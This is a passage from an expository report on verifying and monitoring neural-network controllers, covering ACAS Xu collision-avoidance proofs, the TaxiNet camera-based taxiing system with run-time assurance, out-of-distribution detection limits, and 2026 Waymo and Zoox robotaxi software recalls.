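In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove a similar rule, which limits the score of "clear of conflict" for distant, slow intruders, for 41 networks, an average of 2.7 hours each. It ran out of time on the other four. The same networks are still a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 questions about them, with a total time limit of six hours, or just under two minutes per question.

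The largest network in the 2026 competition classifies images and has 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Its inclusion does not mean that any tool proved something about it. Image problems also tend to be narrower. They usually involve checking whether small changes to one particular picture can alter the network's answer, whereas the ACAS Xu rules cover wide ranges of distance, direction and speed. A competition problem on Lyapunov stability uses a much smaller network, with 275 parameters.

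Larger and faster verifiers can still make mistakes. Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result. In the competition, a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. The organisers check counterexamples by running the network on them, but they have no equally simple way to check a proof. They discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Yang and colleagues used for their pendulum, won in 2026. The runner-up was vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant.

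### Why a correct decision does not make a safe flight

Suppose the ownship meets an intruder head-on and its network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. The network never advises "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the rule that Reluplex proved. But the ownship's heading only swings between 0 and 3 degrees to the left. After 10,000 feet, the ownship is about 260 feet off its original line, and the two aircraft may still collide. Proving the rule for each decision doesn't prove that the flight is safe, because safety also depends on the sequence of decisions and how the aircraft moves between them.

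Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop of networks and aircraft is safe. They made the generous assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory instantly and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A collision here means what aviation calls a *near mid-air collision*, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet (152 metres) apart horizontally with no vertical separation, but need not touch.

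Their method, *backward reachability*, starts from the collision. Suppose the aircraft are 400 feet apart and the last advisory was "strong right". The equations of flight then give their exact positions one second earlier. If the network would have advised something else in those positions, the collision cannot have happened this way, and the program drops that possibility. Otherwise it goes back another second. If no possibilities are left, the search has proved safety. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, it has found a complete flight that ends in a collision, because every encounter begins outside the system's range.

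The program handles whole sets of states at once, so it needs the networks' advisory for every state in a set. Bak and Tran therefore round the measurements before they enter the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states that round to the same values then get the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once. The rounding divides the possible collisions into 1,267,200 cells, which the program can check independently.

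Because rounding changes the system slightly, Bak and Tran replay each collision on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft then miss each other, they continue the search on a finer grid.

### The collisions

The attempted proof failed, usually within a minute, because the program found collisions that also happened with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four in detail. (A speed of 100 feet per second is about 110 km/h.)

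| Ownship speed, ft/s | Intruder speed, ft/s | What happened | Final distance, ft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 1,113 | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow to get clear. | 309 |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship was moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back. | 254 |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft started at different altitudes, and the networks kept advising right turns until the end. | 498.5 |
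| 111 | 390 | The advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right" shortly before the collision. | under 500 |

A longer range might prevent the first collision. The second is more worrying because the system caused it. The starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran give imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight.

Bak and Tran think the fourth collision probably comes from how the system represents direction. Angles run from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends mean "directly behind". When the intruder crossed directly behind the aircraft, the input jumped from one end to the other, and the advisory reversed. A check of single decisions can include both angles and still miss this problem, because it does not compare one second's advisory with the next.

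Random simulation finds some collisions too. With both aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. Simulation missed the more surprising cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, every intruder that collided flew faster than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

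However, we can't tell from a counterexample how often such an encounter would occur. An intruder flying near the speed of sound must rarely come up behind a drone flying at 125 km/h. Developers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by simulating realistic traffic with and without the system and comparing the number of collisions. This is a sensible way to estimate the overall benefit, since no system can always avoid a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it. But a system can do well on this measure by preventing many collisions and still cause a few like the second one in the table.

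Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system is safe, under their assumptions, for a narrower range of ownship speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to the original networks, but an aircraft could fly with the rounding built in, which Bak and Tran suggest might make certification easier. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two fast aircraft flying head-on can close at 2,400 feet per second and so cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to the time in between.

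### What complete coverage achieves

A completed check ensures that no new value within the assumed range can make a single decision break the rules that were checked. But covering every input does not cover every encounter. An intruder flying at 1,000 feet per second that turns by 1.5 degrees per second for 20 seconds ends up about 5,100 feet to the side of its original straight path. The measurements stay within the assumed range throughout, so the rules about single decisions still hold, but the proof about the flight no longer applies because it assumed a straight path.

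Sensor errors affect even the rules about single decisions, because those rules apply to the intruder's measured position rather than its true one. At 30,000 feet, an error of one degree in the measured direction misplaces the intruder by about 520 feet, more than the radius of the collision zone. The inputs also describe only one intruder, so no box of input values, however large, covers an encounter with two.

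Researchers can add some of these things to the model, though this does not help with situations that nobody foresaw. Bak and Tran cite a 2019 method by Julian and Kochenderfer that can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and a pilot's delay. It proved safety for a simpler collision-avoidance system with smaller networks, but only with both speeds fixed, and the proof took 227 hours of processor time.

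All these findings are about the 45 networks, which both Katz and colleagues and Bak and Tran describe as an early prototype. Neither paper tests ACAS Xu as later standardised. Bak and Tran also did not analyse the original lookup table, so the collisions they found do not show whether the fault was already in the table or arose when researchers compressed it.

### What closed-loop tools can verify in 2026

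Most tools for closed loops work forwards in time. They take a set of starting states, bound the commands that the network can give over that set, and calculate a set that contains every state the plant can reach before the next command. They then repeat the process from the new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe from every starting state for the period covered. However, each set also includes some states that the plant cannot reach, and this excess can build up until the tool cannot prove that a safe system is safe.

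*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four such tools performed on 12 standard problems. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. All four tools verified a neural cruise control that must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. CORA, one of them, took 33 seconds to prove that a drone with 12 state variables reaches its target height within five seconds from any start in a box less than a metre wide. Li and colleagues had only simulations for a system with that many variables, but proving stability over a large region is much harder than verifying a five-second flight from a small box.

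The problems also include a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The ownship is descending from about 130 feet above the intruder and must stay more than 100 feet from the intruder's altitude at each of the next ten one-second steps. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, proved that it does when descending at 19.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5, the ownship stays far enough away if the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations that the advisory allows, but not if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

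No tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem with only four state variables, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft. The simulations looked fine, but the sets CORA calculated grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach completed a proof only after halving the range of starting speeds.

Small modelling choices can also reverse a result. In a pendulum problem, the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools modelled it that way and proved that the rod moves into the required range of angles in time. The fourth, immrax, treated the command as changing continuously and, for the same network and pendulum, found a starting state from which the rod arrives too late.

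## TaxiNet: steering an aircraft from camera images, with a monitor and a fallback

An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, but a colour photograph of a runway contains more than 200,000 numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of them look like a runway. TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centreline, has become a common test case for this problem. Several research groups have studied versions of it, mostly in the flight simulator X-Plane.

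### From a photograph to a steering angle

A camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B, a small propeller aircraft, looks forward along the runway. From each picture, the network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline in metres and its heading θ relative to the runway in degrees. A simple formula then sets the steering angle φ. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give it as

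φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the aircraft is 5 metres to the right of the centreline and points straight ahead, it steers 3.7 degrees to the left. It taxis at 5 m/s and has 5 metres between its front and back wheels, so it turns at about 3.7 degrees per second. With perfect estimates and small angles, its offset p from the centreline obeys p″ + 0.44p′ + 0.065p = 0, which is stable. An aircraft that starts 8 metres to one side is within half a metre of the centreline after 15 seconds.

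The difficulty therefore lies in the estimates. A constant error of 1 metre in p makes the aircraft settle 1 metre from the centreline, and a constant error of 1 degree in θ makes it settle 0.6 metres away. Boeing requires the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres, so a constant heading error of about 2.5 degrees is enough to violate this requirement. Errors that change sign from one picture to the next largely cancel out. A stability proof can treat all these errors as a bounded disturbance, but it needs a bound that holds for every picture the camera might take.

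Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, measured how often the loop fails. They simulated over 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, with random daylight hours, weather and starting positions. The aircraft started up to 8 metres off the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds, then stay there. It did so in 55.2 percent of the runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true values and repeated the failed runs, every one succeeded, so the network caused all of these failures.

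Some of the causes were easy to guess, such as dim light in the early morning. Another was a second runway that crosses the first and interrupts its painted lines. The network also did badly on clear afternoons, when the pictures are bright and sharp. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon failures largely disappeared. Retraining on more varied pictures raised the success rate to as much as 83 percent and cut departures from the runway to 0.6 percent, but the retrained network still could not handle the crossing.

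### Replacing the camera with something smaller

An analyst needs a mathematical description of the camera to prove anything about all possible runs. Katz and colleagues used a *generative adversarial network*, in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other variation, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. They then connected the generator's output to the steering network's input. The combined network has only four inputs, few enough for a verifier to handle.

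They divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause. A reachability analysis like the one for ACAS Xu then followed the aircraft from cell to cell. From any start on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a narrow band around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

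This proof covers every picture the generator can produce, and no others. Its 10,000 training pictures all come from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and other weather and times of day were left for future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) points out that the verification also needed simplifications. The pictures were reduced from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey, and a smaller network imitated the original generator. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs after their first verification results showed that the generator produced flawed pictures at the ends of that range. This is reasonable if the flaws never occur in real pictures, but that is the analyst's judgement and not part of the proof.

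Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, kept the simulator's full-size pictures and looked for failures instead of a proof. They laid a grid of about a million points over the aircraft's position and heading, rendered the picture at each point, and recorded the steering command. They then worked backwards from the edges of the runway to calculate the set of states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway. This took 6.5 hours, and they estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days.

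The set was larger on the right of the centreline, because a camera on the right wing captures less of the runway from there. It was also unexpectedly large for morning starts 110 metres along the runway. There the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft completed its run. The aircraft also completed its run at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Further along the runway, darkness had the opposite effect, because it hid the real centreline.

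Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find the failure at the marking. At 6 seconds per run, that takes only about 15 minutes, so a random search would have found this failure too. The grid's advantage is that it shows the full extent of the failure and allows a comparison between morning and night. But this method assumes that the simulator's images resemble real ones, and it interpolates between grid points, so finding no failures would not prove that there are none. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) adds time of day and cloud cover as variables. For starts at 110 metres, it finds that the aircraft's evening shadow makes little difference, although shadows had caused errors in the version of the network that Fremont and colleagues tested.

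### Treating the network's mistakes as chance

A third approach describes the camera and network together by their error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures from Boeing. They sorted headings into three classes (left, straight and right) and positions into five, then counted how often the network confused one class with another. Of the 7,035 pictures in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network classed 67.5 percent correctly, 30.4 percent as left and 2.1 percent as right.

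With these frequencies, the loop can be modelled as a *Markov chain*, which moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. A program can then calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from it. If the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight, the first estimate has a 27 percent chance of making it turn right by mistake. The next estimate, made from the new position, has a 3.7 percent chance of being so wrong that the aircraft turns right again and exceeds the 35-degree limit. The published frequencies therefore give a chance of about 1 percent that the aircraft has turned too far after two decisions.

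Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a check for patterns of neuron activity linked to large errors. Of the pictures, 82.1 percent passed. If a picture fails, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it stops. The same calculation, using only the pictures that passed, gives a chance of about 0.4 percent instead of 1 percent.

They state their main assumption, which is that the mix of pictures in operation is the same as in the data. The model also draws each mistake independently of the last, so if 17.9 percent of pictures fail the check, the chance of three failures in a row is only 0.6 percent. But a shadow or a puddle stays in view for many pictures, so real mistakes come in runs, and runs of similar mistakes push the aircraft off course. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by building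 a separate model of the network's mistakes for each environmental condition. Someone must still list the conditions and collect pictures of each.

### How unusual is a picture?

All three analyses depend on real pictures resembling the ones the analysts used, so it would help to measure the resemblance. The obvious measure is *pixel distance*, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Katz and colleagues use it to check their generator against its training pictures.

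Pixel distance is a poor measure of danger. In one of the 128-pixel pictures, with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), a thin, even haze that brightens every pixel by 0.1 changes the picture by a distance of √(128 × 0.01) = 1.13. The haze has no effect on the steering, because the system shifts every picture to the same average brightness before passing it to the network. If a centreline dash that covers two pixels and is 0.5 brighter than the tarmac is moved to a false position, four pixels change by 0.5 each. The distance is then √(4 × 0.25) = 1, which is less than for the harmless haze. A patch of fog that only hides the dash gives an even smaller distance of 0.71.

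The simulator tests confirm this. Fremont and colleagues dropped tyre marks on the runway from their tests because the effect was negligible, while the painted marking in Chakraborty and Bansal's study led the aircraft off the edge. Night changes almost every pixel, yet it made the aircraft safer at that spot. Small disturbances can also make the taxiing system fail. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) searched for the most likely sequences of small image disturbances that cause failure, and found some that were more likely than those found by simpler searches.

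It makes more sense to compare generated and real pictures by what the network estimates from them. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does this for a new kind of artificial camera, plotting the positions estimated from both kinds of picture against the true positions. The paper tests the artificial camera on taxiing and runs its full verification on emergency braking, which it describes as still unsolved.

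### Detecting novelty, and the cost of false alarms

*Out-of-distribution detection* means trying to recognise unfamiliar inputs during operation. A detector scores how much each picture differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score is often a distance or an estimated probability (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*). Designers usually compute it from the features that a network extracts rather than from raw pixels.

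A detector can miss a novel scene or raise a false alarm on a familiar one. Lowering the threshold reduces the misses and increases the false alarms. Because real novelty is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber true ones. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is novel, and consider a million scenes, with invented error rates:

| Detector | Novel scenes caught | Novel scenes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
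| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low threshold: catches 99%, false alarm on 1% of familiar scenes | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| High threshold: catches 80%, false alarm on 0.01% | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| No detector | 0 | 100 | 0 | – |

If each alarm stops the aircraft, the low threshold catches 19 more novel scenes than the high one, at a price of 9,899 more needless stops, or 521 for each extra catch. Whether this is worth it depends on the harm that a missed scene does. The standard measure of a detector's error ignores that harm. With α as the share of novel scenes, it is

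error = (1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate

By this measure, having no detector is best, with an error of 0.01 percent, compared with 0.012 percent for the high threshold and 1 percent for the low one.

Another problem with the table is that measuring the 99 percent requires collecting novel scenes, and testers can only collect the kinds they have thought of.

### The limit on detecting arbitrary novelty

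Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that no method can learn to detect every kind of novelty, because a detector learns only from familiar examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extended the result. Suppose the training pictures include no wet runways. Wet runways might be a normal part of operation that the sample missed, or they might be the novelty that the detector should catch. The training data are the same in both cases, but the right answers are opposite, so any detector is wrong in one of them.

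Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detecting novel inputs can be impossible even with unlimited samples and no overlap between familiar and novel inputs. They also show that detection is possible if novel inputs always lie at least a known distance τ from all familiar ones. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This detector never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow. Fang and colleagues also note that the conditions for their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

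For a runway camera, the difficulty then lies in choosing how to measure distance. Measured in pixels, the image with the misplaced centreline was closer to the original than the one with harmless haze, so no value of τ includes the haze but excludes the misplaced centreline. A distance between learned features may work better, but nobody can test it on new situations that have not yet occurred.

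One reply is that a controller doesn't need to recognise all novelty. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge an unusual input by its effect on the whole system. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) applies this idea. Its method trains a robot's controller with a guaranteed minimum average performance in environments like the training ones. If performance in a new environment falls below that minimum, the detector raises an alarm. Denser obstacles can trigger it, but new colours or lighting do not unless they make the robot perform worse.

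I think the reply is right but incomplete, because a detector that must observe the costs first can't give early warning. For an aircraft, the first high cost may be leaving the runway. Predicting the harm from the picture alone would again mean guessing about pictures unlike any in the training data. The alternative is to measure the approaching harm by other means, such as a second estimate of the aircraft's position.

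### Run-time assurance, step by step

*Run-time assurance* puts small, simple components around a learned controller that nobody can fully verify. These components, which de Niza, Andersson and Moreno call *enforcers*, check whether each output is safe before it takes effect. Usually, a *monitor* estimates how close the system is to a limit, a *switching rule* determines when to take control away from the network, and a *backup* controller then brings the system to safety.

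The switching rule has to act while the backup can still succeed, which depends on the physics. Suppose the backup for a taxiing aircraft is to brake in a straight line at 2 m/s², after a delay of one second. From 5 m/s, the aircraft rolls 5 metres during the delay and 6.25 metres while braking, or 11.25 metres in all. With the edge of the runway 10 metres from the centreline and the aircraft pointing outwards at an angle θ, the backup succeeds if

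p + 11.25 sin θ ≤ 10

The monitor can wait until the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline at 10 degrees, but must act by 4.4 metres at 30 degrees. The states within such limits are the backup's *recoverable set*. If the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's position may be wrong by a metre, the rule must subtract another metre from each limit.

Slowing down enlarges the recoverable set. At 2.5 m/s the aircraft needs only about 4.1 metres to stop, and the limit at 30 degrees rises from 4.4 to 8 metres, so a reduced speed is a useful middle stage between normal operation and a full stop. Stopping also carries risk, because other aircraft use the runway. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all, so it needs a backup that can keep flying.

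### Barrier functions and predictive safety filters

A *safety filter* changes the learned controller's command only as much as necessary, whereas a switch replaces the controller completely. Schoellig and colleagues list barrier functions and safety filters among the ways to make model-based reinforcement learning safe.

A *barrier function* h is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. (The barrier certificate B in the earlier example has the opposite sign.) The filter allows a command only if

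h′ ≥ −αh

so that the system may approach the edge, but ever more slowly. For the right-hand edge of the runway, take h = 10 − p and α = 0.2 per second. The sideways speed may then be at most 1 m/s when the aircraft is 5 metres out, and 0.2 m/s at 9 metres. If the network's command respects this limit, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies the nearest command that does. The check takes almost no computing time.

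But this h is too simple for a real aircraft because it ignores the heading. If the aircraft is 9 metres out and pointing outwards at 30 degrees, it is moving sideways at 2.5 m/s, and no steering command can change that immediately. The function has to include the heading so that the filter intervenes earlier. The braking condition above gives such a function, h = 10 − p − 11.25 sin θ. Finding a good barrier function is hard for complicated systems, and a conservative one excludes many safe states.

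A *predictive safety filter* avoids the search for a formula. At every step, it uses a model of the plant to look for a plan, a series of commands that would follow the network's proposed command and bring the system to a known safe state, such as being stopped on the runway. If it finds one, it lets the network's command through and stores the plan. Otherwise, it follows the last plan it found.

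Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres out and pointing outwards at 30 degrees. With the one-second delay, braking in a straight line would take it to 10.6 metres, over the edge. A plan that steers back at 20 degrees reaches at most 9.3 metres, after which the aircraft can stop. A predictive filter can find this plan and allow the state, while the barrier function based on braking forbids it. However, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem many times a second, and for a nonlinear plant the solver may not find a plan in time even if one exists.

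Both methods depend on the plant model. If the runway is slippery and the aircraft brakes at 0.5 m/s² instead of 2, it needs 30 metres to stop. At 30 degrees it would drift 15 metres sideways, so braking could not recover it even if it started on the centreline. The filters would still indicate no problem unless their designer had allowed for such poor braking.

### The tests of a monitored TaxiNet

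Darren Cofer's group at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, built a run-time assurance system for Boeing's taxiing aircraft with money from the US defence research agency DARPA. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline without the neural network:

- one adds up the velocities measured by GPS
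- one looks for the centreline in the camera picture with conventional edge and pattern detection
- one adds up the accelerations measured by inertial sensors

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a manager then sets the speed to normal, slow or halt, based on where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest. The group generated both components from formal specifications, together with proofs that the components meet those specifications. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, but it only helps decide when the aircraft may resume after slowing or stopping. This minor role seems sensible, given the limits on novelty detection.

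To test the system, the group deliberately trained networks on too narrow a range of images. One was trained only on morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace says the demonstration ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform with a simulated defect. Cofer does not report the number of runs, so the tests show that the arrangement can work but not how reliably. The monitors did not have to identify what was wrong with the network, which is encouraging because they would react the same way to a cause nobody had foreseen.

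The group later moved from ground tests to a flight demonstration of run-time assurance with a neural network for collision avoidance, which Cofer reports in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*.

A landing aircraft needs a different check. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellites. A receiver usually picks up more satellites than it needs, so it can test whether their signals are consistent with a single position. In the landing system, a network finds several features of the runway and estimates its uncertainty about each. For example, the four corners of a runway give eight coordinates in the image, while the aircraft's position and orientation are only six numbers. The two extra coordinates let the system check whether the corners are consistent with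 each other. If one corner is badly wrong, no position and orientation fit all four, and the system raises an alarm.

### When the monitor fails with the network

The main objection to run-time assurance is that the monitor and backup may depend on the same sensors and the same model as the network. In the landing system, for example, if the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, all four corner estimates may be consistent with the same wrong position. The check would then miss the error, because it only detects inconsistencies between the corners.

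Even a small overlap between the causes of network and monitor failures can make it much more likely that both fail together. Suppose the network fails dangerously once in 1,000 runs, and the monitor also fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million runs. But if 5 percent of the network's failures have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, both fail together about once in 20,000 runs, or 50 times as often.

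Cofer's design addresses much of the objection, because GPS and inertial sensors do not use the camera. Fog, shadows and darkness cannot directly corrupt their readings. However, the GPS monitor adds up velocities, so its position is only as good as its starting value, and the design resets it using the conventional line detector, which relies on the camera. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two monitors. A painted marking that both the network and the line detector misread, like the one Chakraborty and Bansal found, could therefore cause errors in all three monitors. Cofer reports no test of this. Requiring the camera and GPS to agree before a reset would reduce the risk but cause more unnecessary stops.

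The shared model is harder to remove. Cofer's system uses stored braking profiles to predict where the aircraft will stop, and an icy runway makes those predictions wrong whichever monitor is used. A sensor for runway grip would help, but designers would have to foresee the problem of ice to include one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that autonomous systems cannot in practice be proven safe unless their environment is restricted, because designers cannot identify everything in it that affects the learned parts.

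Cofer also asks whether a monitor and backup can be simpler than the network they guard. For taxiing they can, because the limit is a distance from a line and the backup is a brake. The monitors can therefore catch a new value outside the network's training range, or even a new kind of picture, as long as the result is a drift towards the edge. However, another aircraft standing on the centreline would not trigger the three position monitors, just as nothing in the cruise control would make it stop for the lorry.

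## Robotaxis in floods, smoke and road works: the recalls of 2026

A robotaxi carries passengers through a city without a driver, so it must do much more than follow a centreline. Its driving system has several parts rather than a single neural network. *Perception* software turns sensor readings and maps into a description of the scene, *planning* software chooses a path and a speed, and *control* software steers and brakes to follow them. Remote staff can help a car in difficulty, and the operating company restricts where and in what weather its cars may drive.

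In 2026, Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) and Zoox (owned by Amazon) recalled this software several times. In such a recall, the company notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, of a defect that it intends to fix. The cars usually stay in service and receive new software remotely. The companies write these notices, so the causes given below are mostly their own accounts. They do not blame a particular network in any of them.

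### A car that slowed for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted in May, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* later reported that the flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

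The perception system had worked, at least in part, and the mistake was the decision to continue. The notice does not explain that decision, but a plausible guess is that the software compared the danger of the water with the danger of stopping on a fast road. If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above about 1 percent. Software that underestimates the danger of the water, or requires more certainty before stopping, will drive on.

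Nothing in the notice suggests a fault in the steering or brakes before the car entered the water. The water then changed the plant. As a rough illustration, a car of 2.2 tonnes with a watertight underside of 8 square metres loses about half its tyre grip when the water stands 14 cm above the underside, because the water supports half the car's weight. At 28 cm the car floats and turning the wheels no longer steers it, so a stability proof for a car on a road would not apply.

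On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to restrict driving on faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This narrowed the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is designed to operate, but did not change how a car reacts to water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA required an amended report describing it. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The interim rules were probably not enough, though some cars may have entered flooded streets before Waymo introduced them.

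### Cones, ramps and an empty lane

Waymo's June recall concerned freeway road works. On 11 April, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned work zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists these 13 events and refers to others. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all with Waymo's fifth-generation system. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights.

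Waymo states that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs, which is a failure of perception. For the Bay Area, it states that the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

A hypothetical planner shows why these causes are hard to separate. It scores each possible path and takes the one with the lowest score. Staying in the open lane, among merging traffic, scores 5. The closed lane is empty, so its score is just the penalty for entering a work zone multiplied by the estimated probability that there is one. With a penalty of 100 and a probability of 90 percent, the closed lane scores 90 and the car stays out. The car enters if the perception system puts the probability at only 4 percent, which lowers the score to 4. It also enters if the probability is 100 percent but the designers set the penalty at 3. Waymo's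 real planner is surely more complicated, but it must make some trade-off of this kind.

The remedy addressed both causes. The new software recognises work zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car even for a possible work zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help. Updates began on 16 June and had reached every driverless car by 29 June. Freeway driving resumed gradually from 25 June.

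### A fire behind smoke

On 20 June, an empty Zoox car in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it backwards, and the emergency crew placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events. It recalled the software in 105 vehicles because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. As an interim measure, Zoox strengthened its procedures for keeping cars away from active fires, and on 15 July it released an update to all affected cars.

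Of these incidents, the one in which the car braked hard while swerving comes closest to a control problem. But the notice mentions no skid or oscillation, and the car more likely made a normal emergency response too late. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres to stop from v metres per second. If it can see 20 metres ahead, it can safely drive at about 46 km/h. If smoke cuts the view to 5 metres, the safe speed is about 19 km/h. If the perception system doesn't detect that smoke has shortened the view, nothing prompts the planner to slow down, and the car can be going too fast to stop within the distance it can see, even with good brakes.

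### Closed lanes again, and a hidden police officer

The freeway problem came back in the autumn. Recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered closed lanes on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake highway-patrol cars that were running a *traffic break*. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that, during a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back.

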